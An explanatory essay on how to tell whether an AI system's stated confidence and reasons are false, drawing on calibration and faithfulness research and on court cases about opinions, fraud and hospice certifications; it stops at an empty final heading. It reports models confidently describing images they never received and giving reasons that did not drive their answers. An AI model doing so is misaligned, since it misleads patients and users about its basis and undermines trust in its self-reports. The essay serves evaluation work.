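# Whether an AI system's stated confidence or reasons can be false, and how to grade them

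## What a statement of confidence or a reason claims

An AI system can usually state how confident it is in its answer and give a reason for that answer. These statements describe the system as well as the world, and people who have no other way to check an answer tend to rely on them. Suppose a system, shown a photograph of an abnormal patch of skin, replies, "I am 85% confident this skin lesion is benign, because its border is regular." Benign means not cancerous, and a ragged border is one of the signs doctors look for when they suspect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

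That sentence makes at least six claims. Four are explicit: the lesion is benign, the system is 85% sure, the border is regular, and the regular border led to the answer. A listener will also assume that answers given at 85% confidence are right about 85% of the time, and that this answer is based on a proper examination. Any of the six can be false while the other five are true.

| Claim | How it can be false while the rest hold |
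|---|---|
| The lesion is benign | It is a melanoma with a smooth edge, one of the 15 in 100 errors that a figure of 85% allows for. |
| The system is 85% sure | Asked about this photograph 100 times, it answers "benign" only 55 times. Over thousands of other lesions its figures have held up. |
| Answers given at 85% are right about 85% of the time | On this lesion it is right, and 85 of 100 repeated answers agree. Over 1,000 lesions, its answers at 85% were right 600 times. |
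| The border is regular | One side has a notch, which the system misread as smooth. The misreading did lead to the answer, and the lesion is harmless anyway. |
| The regular border led to the answer | The border is regular, but the system would have answered "benign" for any border, because a note gave the patient's age as 19. |
| A proper examination lies behind the answer | The system used the border of one photograph and ignored two more in the file, which showed the lesion growing. |

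Real systems produce sentences much like the invented one. *VL-MedGuide* (2025), which describes a model for diagnosing skin disease, includes sample rationales that cite asymmetry, irregular borders and mixed colours for a melanoma, and well-defined borders for a harmless growth.

One fault can make several claims false at once. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants visual questions from 20 categories without the images. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro, 200 times per image type, to describe and diagnose medical images it had never received, including pictures of patients' skin, and melanoma was among the common diagnoses. If the photograph in the running example had failed to upload,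 the model would not have examined it and the border could not have led to the model's conclusion, though the lesion might still be benign and its border regular.

Models also often answer correctly without the picture. The models that Asadi and colleagues tried kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests without the images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46% of questions, though this figure overstates how often any single model did so. The paper's explanation is that training gives a model little reason to use the image when the question already gives away the answer, and includes no examples without an image.

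### Terms for checking the claims

The figure of 85%, or a word such as "probably", is the system's *stated confidence*. The clause after "because" is its *stated reason*, and so is any step-by-step reasoning it writes out before answering. Stated confidence and stated reasons are both *self-reports*, which are statements that a person or an AI system makes about its own state, reasoning or actions. The stated reason also contains an ordinary fact, the shape of the border, which anyone with the photograph can check. Courts pay close attention to such embedded facts when deciding whether an opinion amounts to fraud.

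*Ground truth* is an independent record of the right answer. For the lesion, it would be a biopsy report by a pathologist who examined the tissue and never saw the system's reply. Graders often lack such a record. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked three cheap or mid-priced models for diagnoses, each with a confidence rating from one to five and a short rationale. As a reference, they used the opinions of three dermatologists per case. On 78 cases that were harder than average, they could compare each dermatologist with the other two, and one dermatologist's first diagnosis matched the consensus of the other two only 29% of the time. When a model disagrees with such a panel, the panel may be wrong.

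A system is *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If it gives 200 answers a confidence of 85% and about 170 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. A single answer can't show whether a system is calibrated. In the dermatology study, diagnoses that Gemini 3 Flash Preview rated five out of five appeared on at least one dermatologist's list 67% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 47%. Dolphin and Knowles count five out of five as a claim of 100%. This is debatable, because a person who ticks "5" may only mean that they are as sure as they ever get.

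Their other finding does not depend on that choice. The models' ratings for their first diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2, varied little, and were only weakly correlated with how sure the dermatologists were about the case (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). Confidence that never varies can still be perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where 85% of lesions are benign, a program that answers "benign, 85%" to every photograph is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one patient from another. The program lacks discrimination, the usual term, used in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), for the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones.

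*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason names what produced the answer. If a system bases its answer on the patient's age but cites the border, its reason is unfaithful, even if the border is regular and regular borders are a good sign. This matters in practice for systems that receive notes along with pictures. When Dolphin and Knowles added age, body site, symptoms and other patient details to the photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the doctors more often, by seven percentage points on the loosest measure, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview less often, by four. The written details affected the diagnoses, but the study graded only the diagnoses and the ratings, not whether the rationales mentioned those details.

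An opinion is *sincere* if the speaker holds it as stated. A doctor who says "probably harmless" while privately suspecting melanoma is insincere, even if the lesion turns out to be harmless. For an AI system, *sincere* needs a weaker meaning, which is that the system's words match some measure of its own state. A system that says "85%" and gives the same diagnosis in 85 of 100 repeats is sincere in this sense, but its diagnosis can still be wrong. Yona and colleagues call the errors of a fully confident model "honest mistakes".

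The *basis* of an opinion is the inquiry the speaker had made and the information they had when they gave it. Two doctors may both say a mole is "benign" but have different bases for saying so, if one examined it through a magnifier and asked whether it had changed, while the other only glanced at it from across the room.

### How a model writes a figure and a reason

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, a probability that it comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example of asking a model who directed the film *Fight Club*. The program picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, and gets "David". It adds that token to the text, runs the network again, and gets "Fincher". If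 the user then asks how confident the model is, the program picks "99" and then "%" in the same way, and another draw could have produced a different figure. A model that accepts photographs turns the image into numbers, which the network processes along with the text to produce tokens in the same way.

A model generates its stated confidence without measuring how confident it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes the confidence figure as simply more text, from a model that has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Verbal hedges may also reflect a learned style of communication, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026). Hedges also need converting to percentages before anyone can grade them, because a phrase like "I am not very sure"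 has no fixed numerical value.

A model generates reasons in the same way. In the skin-lesion sentence, the words "because its border is regular" come after "benign", so they cannot have produced that word, though they may correctly describe what did. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, because it becomes part of the network's input. But it might not have any influence, and it might omit other things that did. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore treat written reasoning as a self-description to be checked against behaviour.

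A model's stated confidence figure draws on something it computed during the answer, at least when the figure comes after the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered, swapped and blocked activity inside models to find out where the figure comes from. The models gathered information about confidence from the answer's tokens, stored it at the first position after the answer, and used it to write the figure. This information also explained variation in the stated figures that the token probabilities did not.

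However, the connection looks loose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared stated confidence in four models with a separate, calibrated measure of their confidence and found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, so the two share about a tenth to a sixth of their variation. Each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. A stated figure is therefore some evidence about the state of the model that wrote it, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured for each model.

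### Stand-ins for a model's own state

A grader needs something to compare "I am 85% confident" with before calling it true or false of the system. Researchers use three proxies, and they call an estimate from any of them *intrinsic confidence*.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to measure how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. In Keeling and Street's example, a model that names David Fincher as a film's director in 95 of 100 trials has a confidence of about 95%. If it names him 40 times and two other directors in the remaining 60, the estimate falls to about 40%. Another way is to use the model's output probabilities. Researchers can ask the model whether it is true or false that Fincher directed the film, and use the probability it assigns to "True". A third way is to use the model's internal activity. Researchers typically train a small classifier,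 called a probe, to predict from the numbers inside the network whether an answer is correct.

Each has known faults. Output probabilities attach to tokens, whereas confidence attaches to claims, and a model can affirm the same claim with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely". Rewording the question shifts the probabilities as well. Agreement among repeats depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The network first gives each token *k* a raw score *x*, and the program converts the scores into probabilities by the formula

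$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. Take a network that scores "benign" at 2 and "malignant" at 0, with no other candidates. At a temperature of 1 it will answer "benign" in 88% of trials, at 0.5 in 98% and at 2 in 73%. The photograph and the network have not changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens, but they add that nobody has yet shown why the resulting spread of answers should track a model's confidence.

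Different stand-ins for a model's confidence can also give conflicting results. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a very small model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, while its internal activity lies close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. A grader who counted answers would call the model confident, but one who used a probe on its internal activity would not. Over whole test sets the difference is smaller. For one seven-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions, a measure based on repeated answers scored 0.87 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding token probabilities and internal activity raised the score to 0.91.

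Researchers disagree about how checkable sincerity is. Yona and colleagues consider the match between a model's words and its state (faithful calibration, or "faithful uncertainty" in their terms) a more tractable goal than truth, because everything needed to check it is inside the system. Liang and colleagues hold that uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, so researchers can only test a measure of it against something else, usually correctness. Both views can be right. A grader can compare the model's words with its state without knowing anything about the lesion, but the verdict holds only relative to the measure the grader chose to stand in for that state, and a careful grader will say which measure they used.

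Whether a model has any state that should be called a "belief" is also disputed, and Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive. From here on, a model's "belief" means only what one of these measures records.

### Whether and when the answer arrives

Sometimes the grader already knows the answer, such as when a biopsy result is on file that the system has not seen. The grader can then mark the diagnosis immediately and, with enough cases, the calibration too. The reason and the basis still need separate checks, because models can give a correct diagnosis for an image they never received.

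In other cases the answer will come later, when a surgeon removes the lesion or the patient returns after a year, so the grader has to record the system's stated confidence beforehand. Doctors mostly remove the lesions that worry them, so results come back for a suspicious minority, and the grader may learn little from those about the system's accuracy on the rest.

Often no one learns the true diagnosis. If doctor and patient agree to leave a harmless-looking mole alone, no pathologist ever sees it. A grader who has only a panel's opinion is in much the same position, even if the data file lists that opinion as the diagnosis. Pres and colleagues point out that calibration requires an outside source of truth, while many checks of a model against its own behaviour do not. Without that source, the grader cannot assess calibration but can still compare the stated border with the photograph,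 repeat the question to see whether the answers agree, retouch the border to see whether the diagnosis changes, and find out which images the system received.

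## When courts treat an opinion as fraud

For well over a century, judges in England and the United States have had to decide when someone who gives an opinion or a reason has said something false. Their cases concern loans, hotels and shares, but the judges had to separate much the same claims as those in the skin-lesion sentence: what the speaker believed, why the speaker acted, whether the supporting facts were true, and what inquiry the opinion was based on.

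### What an opinion implies at common law

The directors of an English company issued a circular asking the public for a loan. They wrote that the money would pay for alterations to the buildings, for horses and vans, and for developing the supply of fish. In fact they wanted it to pay pressing debts. The company was short of cash and owed £5,000 to its bankers, another £5,000 on a mortgage due in two months, and large sums to tradesmen. When a lender sued the directors for deceit, they argued that they had stated only an intention, and that stating an intention that is never carried out is not misstating a fact.

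The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885). Lord Justice Bowen wrote that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", so anyone who misdescribes it misstates a fact. He granted that a state of mind is very difficult to prove. The judges found proof in the company's debts, which the board had discussed with all the defendants present, and in the directors' admissions under cross-examination.

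Lord Justice Cotton accepted that the directors had faith in the company and had lent it their own money, but this did not help them, because they had misstated what the lender's money was for. Bowen also thought the circular gave two false impressions about the company's mortgages, but he did not hold the directors liable for those because the lender had not shown that they were dishonest. Deceit requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false or does not care whether it is true. Lord Justice Fry found that the directors knew their statement about the loan's purpose was false, while Bowen found only that they were reckless.

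An opinion can mislead about the outside world as well as about the speaker's mind. A year earlier, the same court had heard a case about the sale of a hotel. The sellers' auction particulars described the occupant, Frederick Fleck, as "a most desirable tenant". Fleck had paid his spring rent in small amounts and under pressure, and had not paid the midsummer rent by the date of the auction, according to isurv's *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation*, a summary of the 1884 case. He later went into liquidation. The sellers argued that they had only expressed an opinion. The court treated the description as a false assertion that nothing had happened to suggest Fleck was a bad tenant, and let the buyer out of the contract.

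Bowen's reasoning in the hotel case, recounted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2014), depends on who knows the facts. If the seller knows more than the buyer, his opinion implies that he has facts to justify it, but if they know the facts equally well, the buyer learns only what the seller thinks.

Under section 539 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1970s summary of American law on civil wrongs, a listener who does not know the facts may, where it is reasonable, take an opinion to carry one of two assurances. The weaker is that the speaker knows of nothing incompatible with the opinion, and the stronger is that the speaker knows enough to justify it. A doctor who has only glanced at a mole from across the room can honestly give the weaker assurance but not the stronger. According to the official comments, listeners have most reason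 to infer such assurances when the speaker has special knowledge. If they reasonably think that the speaker has examined the matter, he may be liable if he did not examine it, or if he did and found nothing to support his opinion.

### The $42 share price

In December 1986 First American Bankshares, a holding company, began a "freeze-out" merger to end the small shareholders' stake in a Virginia bank. Its subsidiary, Virginia Bankshares, held 85% of the bank, and some 2,000 people held the rest. First American hired an investment bank, which advised that $42 a share was a fair price, relying on market quotations and on unverified information from First American. The Virginia bank's directors approved the price and asked the small shareholders for proxies (authority to cast their votes). The directors wrote that the board had approved the plan because it let these shareholders "achieve a high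 value for their shares".

One shareholder, Sandberg, withheld her proxy and sued. She alleged that the directors did not think the price was high and had backed the merger because they saw no other way to keep their seats on the board. The jury found for her, decided that a proper valuation would have brought her $60 a share, and awarded her the difference of $18 a share.

The directors argued on appeal that a word like "high" is too indefinite to be a false statement of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991). Justice Souter wrote for the majority that directors' statements of reasons or belief are "factual in two senses". Directors who give a reason claim that they acted for that reason, and they also make a claim about its subject, here that $42 was a high price. Shareholders reasonably assume that such a business judgement rests on facts, even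 when the directors express it with a vague adjective.

Souter thought that ordinary evidence could test both claims. Directors leave records, so a shareholder who doubts their stated reason can turn to board minutes and to their other statements. Circumstantial evidence counts too, including whether the facts that would make the reason an honest one existed at the time. Sandberg's side had a good deal of it:

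- The directors had advertised a premium of about 26% over the bank's book value, but the premium vanished once the calculation took in the increased value of the bank's real estate.
- They had pointed out that $42 was about 30% above the last traded price, but not that the holding company dominated the thin market in which the shares traded.
- There was evidence that the bank was worth more than $60 a share as a going concern, and the directors never mentioned that figure.
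- They had disclosed that they would keep their seats after the merger. At least one admitted in testimony that they could not have expected to do so without supporting it.

Most of this evidence concerns the price and is weaker evidence of motive, because a careless director might have believed in the $42 price all along. Only the admission about the seats points directly to a different reason.

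The directors argued as a fallback that they had printed enough true facts for shareholders to judge the price themselves. Souter replied that true facts neutralise a misleading conclusion only when the conflict between them is obvious. If only a financial analyst would notice the conflict, he said, the conclusion still misleads ordinary readers.

Suppose, though, that the directors had voted to save their seats but $42 really was a high price. The majority held that a shareholder could not then win by proving only that the stated motive was false. It expected such cases to be rare, and feared that allowing lawsuits over a director's private thoughts alone would encourage people to sue to extract settlements. Justice Scalia agreed with the result but called it "entirely contrary to the modern law of torts", which allows claims for misrepresented belief. He accepted the departure because,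 in his view, Congress had never created this right to sue. The rule therefore limits who can recover money, but it doesn't make the stated motive true. Likewise, the lesion sentence gives a false reason if the patient's age produced the answer, even when the border is regular.

Sandberg lost, by five votes to four, on a different point. The majority owner had enough votes to approve the merger without the minority shareholders, so the Court held that she could not show that the misleading proxy request had caused a loss she could recover under the statute.

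### Two sentences beginning "We believe"

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered opinions whose sincerity nobody disputed. Omnicare, the largest provider of pharmacy services to residents of American nursing homes, filed a registration statement, the disclosure document that US law requires, before selling shares to the public in 2005. In it, the company said it believed that its contracts and pharmacy practices were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws" and that its contracts with drug manufacturers were "legally and economically valid arrangements". Near the second opinion, it warned that several states had taken action against manufacturers over payments to pharmacies, and that the federal government had expressed "significant concerns" about some rebates.

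The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 lets buyers recover if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits a material fact needed to keep it from misleading readers. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

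The trial judge dismissed the case because the funds had not alleged that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The appeals court revived it, holding that the funds only had to allege that the opinion was wrong. Justice Kagan, writing for seven of the nine justices, rejected both positions. The other two justices agreed with her that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact when it turns out to be wrong.

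She explained the rule with the example of a chief executive whose company makes televisions. If the executive says her TVs have the highest resolution on the market, but a rival released a sharper one last month, her statement is false even if she hadn't heard about the rival's TV. If she instead says "I believe" our TVs have the highest resolution, and does believe it, her statement is true. By saying "I believe", she also admits that she might be wrong.

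Kagan described three ways a stated opinion can create liability. One is lying about one's own belief. An executive does this if she says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution" while knowing that they rank second, or if she says she believes her company's marketing is lawful when she thinks it is illegal.

An opinion can also create liability if it includes a false supporting fact. Suppose the executive says that she believes her sets are the best because the company uses a patented technology that its competitors lack. Even if she sincerely thinks they are the best, the company is liable for the clause after "because" if no such technology exists. The funds could not rely on either ground, because Omnicare's two sentences contained no supporting fact of this kind and the funds did not dispute the company's sincerity.

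Finally, an opinion can mislead readers about its basis. Investors who read "We believe our conduct is lawful" in a registration statement will expect the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. Even if the belief is sincere, the sentence could mislead them if the company never consulted a lawyer, if its own lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government took the opposite view. The same applies to the television executive if she never looked at her competitors' specifications, or if analysts had recently told her about a sharper set.

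Kagan put limits on this. Suppose six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague doubts it. The company can say it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning his doubt, even if he later proves right, because reasonable readers know that people often form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. Readers also consider the speaker's hedges and disclaimers and the industry's customs. In some circumstances, advice from regulators or consistent industry practice might be enough basis for the opinion, even if the company didn't consult a lawyer.

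The wording of an opinion also affects how much investigation it implies. In a footnote, Kagan compared "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" with "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand", and said a reasonable person would think a more detailed investigation lay behind the first. People seldom arrive at a figure like 1.3 million without counting something, but a manager might judge supply "enough" after walking through the warehouse. By the same reasoning, a listener can fairly expect more investigation behind "85%" than behind "probably".

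The Court did not decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone. The funds said one of the company's attorneys had warned that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" under the anti-kickback laws. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the funds had properly alleged that Omnicare left this warning out, and whether the warning was material. If so, the lower court was to decide whether the omission was misleading, considering the attorney's standing and expertise, the other legal information the company had, and the caveats it had printed.

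### The speaker who is right by accident

An executive might think her televisions are second-best but tell investors she believes they are the best, and they might in fact be the best. Under the first route, she has misstated her belief. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless declined to impose liability in such cases, extending to section 11 its 1991 holding about directors' motives. Kagan reasoned that an accidentally correct statement is unlikely to harm anyone and that lawsuits over it might be vexatious.

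Government lawyers had urged the Court to leave that question open and argued against applying the earlier rule to section 11. They said the 1991 decision limited a right to sue that courts had read into a statute, whereas Congress had written the section 11 right itself and meant it to reach beyond ordinary fraud. This is a serious objection, but it concerns whether investors should be able to sue. Neither side denied that the executive's account of her own belief was false, so someone grading sincerity rather than awarding damages has no reason to excuse her.

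### How much basis, and who decides

The U.S. Department of Justice had also proposed its own test. It argued that a person who states an opinion generally conveys that he holds it and has a basis for it that is reasonable in the circumstances. Its brief gives the example of a law clerk who has had weeks to prepare a case. On the eve of the hearing, the judge asks which side should win, and the clerk replies that he thinks the appellant has the better argument.

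If the clerk thinks the argument is weak but has money in the appellant's business, his reply is false. If he believes what he says but has only read a short online summary, his reply is misleading, because the judge will assume that he did the research. If he studied the case with reasonable care and the court then rules the other way, he has done nothing wrong. If the judge had asked for his immediate reaction to a new argument, he would still have to be sincere, but she would have no reason to assume that he had studied the point.

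Kagan's third route is similar to this test, but the person suing has to show more. The funds had alleged that Omnicare lacked "reasonable grounds" for its belief, and she called that insufficient. An investor has to name a particular fact about what the company did or knew, and show that leaving it out made the opinion misleading in context.

Justice Scalia accepted the first two routes and objected to the third. In his account of the common law, listeners mostly hear "I believe" as a disclaimer. They may infer a reasonable basis for the speaker's opinion only in special cases, such as when a doctor speaks to a patient or a jeweller values a diamond. In his view, managers who write "we believe" before a legal claim are signalling that the law is not their field.

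Scalia added that even an expert promises only as much investigation as the expert considers adequate. A client relies on a lawyer to judge how much research a question needs, as well as to answer it. If the lawyer honestly does too little, the client may have a claim for malpractice, but the lawyer has not misrepresented anything. In Scalia's view, a speaker who misjudged how much inquiry was needed was liable only if the speaker intended to deceive.

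Kagan replied that a company does have special knowledge of its own business, including its legal problems, and that Congress had removed the need to prove intent under section 11. The point about intent does not fully answer Scalia's argument, because he was asking what a listener takes an opinion to mean, and removing the intent requirement does not settle that. Her stronger argument is that investors reading a formal document that a company must file to sell them shares can reasonably expect more than an honest guess.

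Kagan and Scalia would disagree less about a medical diagnosis, because Scalia's exceptions include doctors speaking to their patients. Both would expect a doctor who says "benign" to have done some examination. They would still disagree about an honest doctor who examined too little, since Kagan judged the basis for an opinion by what a reasonable listener would expect, while Scalia judged it by what the speaker thought sufficient.

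### Misleading without fraud

The pension funds expressly stated that they were not accusing Omnicare of fraud. Liability under section 11 is strict, so the company can be liable even for an innocent misstatement or omission. Individual directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds for their beliefs. Fraud, by contrast, requires a guilty state of mind, which American lawyers call *scienter*.

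A television executive who states as fact that her company's sets are the sharpest, unaware that a rival released a sharper one last month, exposes the company to liability under section 11 but does not commit fraud. Similarly, Bowen thought the mortgage statements in *Edgington* were false, but the lender could not base a claim on them without proving dishonesty. Strict liability is the closer model for grading an AI system, because a grader can ask whether a statement would mislead without first settling whether the system can intend anything.

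Lower courts soon applied *Omnicare* to fraud as well. Many US shareholder lawsuits rely on Rule 10b-5. Its wording about untrue statements and misleading omissions is nearly identical to section 11's, but it also requires scienter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (2016), federal trial courts in Massachusetts and New York used the new test in Rule 10b-5 cases within about a week of the decision. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit did so later in 2015, and the Second Circuit followed in March 2016, in a case against the drug company Sanofi. The Second Circuit read the third route narrowly. It upheld the dismissal of every claim and ruled that a company need not disclose information merely because it weighs against the company's projections.

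A federal trial court in Louisiana was more hesitant. Executives of ATP Oil & Gas had called the company's liquidity "strong" after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the company went bankrupt in 2012. In a November 2015 ruling, the court doubted that a test designed for strict liability applied directly to fraud, but it still used *Omnicare* as guidance. It dismissed the shareholders' case partly because they had not given strong enough grounds for inferring scienter.

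Bloomberg Law sets out one way to reconcile the two, in which courts use *Omnicare* only to decide whether an opinion was misleading and require separate proof of intent. Courts often treat these questions as one, because evidence that a speaker did not believe an opinion tends to prove both that it was false and that the speaker meant to deceive. When the opinion is sincere, however, the answers can differ. For example, an executive who honestly believes that her company is solvent, but has never looked at the accounts, can mislead investors without intending to.

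## When a certified professional judgement is false

When a professional certifies something, she signs a statement that a condition is met, and a payment or permission depends on her signature. Often the condition is a matter of judgement. American courts have argued about whether a signed judgement can be false in a series of cases about hospices, which care for dying people. The question arises there because the government pays hospices based on a doctor's forecast.

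Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays for hospice care only if doctors certify in writing that the patient is terminally ill, meaning a life expectancy of six months or less. The first certification lasts 90 days. After that, a doctor must recertify the patient every 60 or 90 days, with no limit on the number of renewals. Each certification must include a short narrative about the individual patient, and the hospice must file clinical information that supports the forecast. The certification also matters to patients, because those who choose hospice care give up Medicare's payment for treatment meant to cure them.

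Medicare's contractors pay many hospice bills without reading the medical records. The government can sue to recover money afterwards under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable for three times the loss. The government has to prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement, that the statement was material, and that it caused a payment. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no intent to defraud. Private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

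### The 123 patients

AseraCare ran about 60 hospices in 19 states and got about 95% of its revenue from Medicare. Three former employees sued it in 2008, and the government joined them, alleging that the company set aggressive monthly quotas and billed for patients who were not dying. *United States v. AseraCare, Inc.* (2019), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the government's evidence. The government identified about 2,180 patients for whom AseraCare had billed at least 365 days in a row, and sampled 223 of them. Its medical expert, Solomon Liao, read their records and concluded that 123 had been ineligible.

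The government chose the sample from patients with long stays, so every patient in it had outlived the first six-month forecast. Their survival alone is weak evidence about the doctors' judgement, because some patients will outlive even a careful forecast. Testing whether AseraCare's doctors were calibrated would also require counting the patients who died within six months. The government argued that the records, as they stood when the doctors signed, did not support the forecasts, and it did not rely on the patients' survival.

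The judge split the trial so that the jury would decide whether the claims were false before hearing evidence on whether AseraCare knew they were. For about eight weeks the jurors listened to doctors who disagreed about the same files. One file belonged to Elsin K., who was in hospice care for over a year and died in an AseraCare facility. Liao thought she had chronic illnesses, some of which had recurred for years, but was "overall rather stable, if not improving". AseraCare's expert, Gail Cooney, saw physical and mental decline, less mobility and more pain. Neither disputed the underlying diagnoses. Liao compared each file with published guidelines, while AseraCare's experts weighed the patient's whole history, and the law allowed both methods.

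The jury found that AseraCare had submitted false claims for 104 of the 123 patients. The judge then decided that she should have instructed the jurors that a claim is false only if it contains an objective falsehood, and that a difference of opinion between doctors is not enough to prove one. She ordered a new trial, but then gave judgment for AseraCare without holding one, because she thought the government had no evidence except Liao's opinion.

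The appeals court agreed with her about the law, holding that a doctor's forecast is not false merely because another doctor, reading the records later, reasonably disagrees with it. Liao's own testimony helped AseraCare. He never said that no reasonable doctor could have called these patients terminally ill. He also changed his mind about some of them during the case, yet testified that his earlier and later opinions were both "accurate to a reasonable degree of certainty". If an expert can reach opposite conclusions from the same file without being wrong either time, his disagreement with a colleague is weak evidence that the colleague was wrong.

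The court did not make clinical judgements immune. It named several ways to show that one is false:

- The doctor made no real judgement, because he never reviewed the records or otherwise learned about the patient's condition, or because he rubber-stamped whatever file he received.
- The doctor did not believe that the patient was terminally ill.
- The doctor relied on information that he knew, or had reason to know, was incorrect.
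- No reasonable doctor could have reached that conclusion from the evidence available.

Most items on this list concern the doctor's sincerity and basis for the judgement, much like the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision on company opinions. An outsider can challenge the forecast itself only under the last item, which requires far more than a second opinion.

The court also separated the doctor's statement from the hospice's. The doctor tells the hospice that he judges the patient to be dying, and the hospice tells Medicare that it has obtained that judgement from the right person. A hospice that forged a certificate would therefore make a false statement of its own, even if the patient had only a month to live.

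AseraCare did not win outright. Nine former employees had testified that the company deliberately kept doctors from getting relevant, accurate and complete information. One said that she usually handed a doctor a stack of papers to sign, and another that a doctor "would nod off" while signing. This testimony seems to conflict with the Eleventh Circuit's statement, earlier in its opinion, that nobody accused staff of withholding critical information from doctors. The trial judge had refused to consider such evidence when she decided whether the claims were false. The Eleventh Circuit told her to reconsider the claims in light of all the evidence, but added that the government would have to connect the careless signing to the 123 patients, since a doctor's general habit of signing blindly does not show that he did so for a particular patient, such as Elsin K.

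The case ended about six months later, according to Mintz's *Third Circuit Rejects AseraCare's "Objective Falsity" Requirement* (2020), a law firm's commentary.

### Contrary opinions as evidence

By then another appeals court, the Third Circuit, had rejected the requirement of an objective falsehood in *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2020). Four former employees of a New Jersey hospice company had sued it, alleging that it admitted ineligible patients and told staff to alter certifications. Their expert, Dr Jayes, read the records of 47 patients and found that the documents did not support hospice care in 35% of the certification periods. The company's expert, Dr Hughes, replied that a reasonable doctor could have certified the patient in each of those periods. The trial judge had ruled for the company because the experts merely disagreed.

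The Third Circuit sent the case back. It held that expert disagreement can be evidence of falsity, so a jury may have to choose between the experts. It did not hold that the hospice had made false claims, or that the jury must believe Jayes.

The appeals court reasoned partly from the structure of the Act, which requires proof of both falsity and knowledge. The trial judge had looked for evidence that a doctor lied or took a bribe. The appeals court said such evidence concerns knowledge, so a judge who demands it as proof of falsity makes the plaintiff prove knowledge twice. The court also pointed to the rule on documents. A claim can be "legally false" if it fails a condition for payment, even when every fact in it is true, and one condition of hospice payment is that the filed records support the forecast. An expert who says the records do not support it is giving evidence that this condition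 was not met.

The two hospice cases differ more in their experts' language than in their facts. Jayes said that *any* reasonable doctor would have reached his conclusion about the disputed periods, while Liao had declined to go that far. Jayes's testimony might therefore have reached a jury even under the Eleventh Circuit's test, which can be met by proof that no reasonable doctor could have agreed with the forecast.

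Later the same month, the Ninth Circuit's *Jane Winter v. Gardens Regional Hospital* (2020) extended the argument from hospices to hospital admissions. Winter, a nurse who managed care at the Californian hospital, noticed a surge of patients from nursing homes whose owner had begun helping to run the hospital. In August 2014 the hospital admitted 83.5% of the patients who arrived from those homes. She listed 65 admissions she considered medically unnecessary and estimated that the false claims came to nearly $1.3 million in under two months. When she confronted one doctor, he replied, "You know who I'm getting pressure from." The hospital fired her that November.

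The trial judge dismissed her suit, reasoning that nobody can prove a subjective medical opinion objectively false. The Ninth Circuit reinstated it, noting that Congress wrote "false or fraudulent" into the Act and made no exception for clinical judgements. The court added that a scientifically untrue statement is false, though the person who made it may not be liable if they lacked the required knowledge.

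However, besides offering a rival opinion, Winter alleged that laboratory tests had disproved some of the diagnoses, and that the hospital had admitted patients for psychiatric treatment although it was not a psychiatric hospital. One of these patients, she said, never saw a psychiatrist. The court had to assume that all this was true because it was deciding only whether the suit could proceed.

The judges in *Winter* said they were not contradicting *AseraCare*. They observed that hospice law defers to the doctor's judgement, whereas the rules on hospital admission give a doctor's certification no presumptive weight and test it against the medical record. They added that if *AseraCare* did require objective falsity throughout the Act, they rejected that requirement.

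### What the doctor's signature claims

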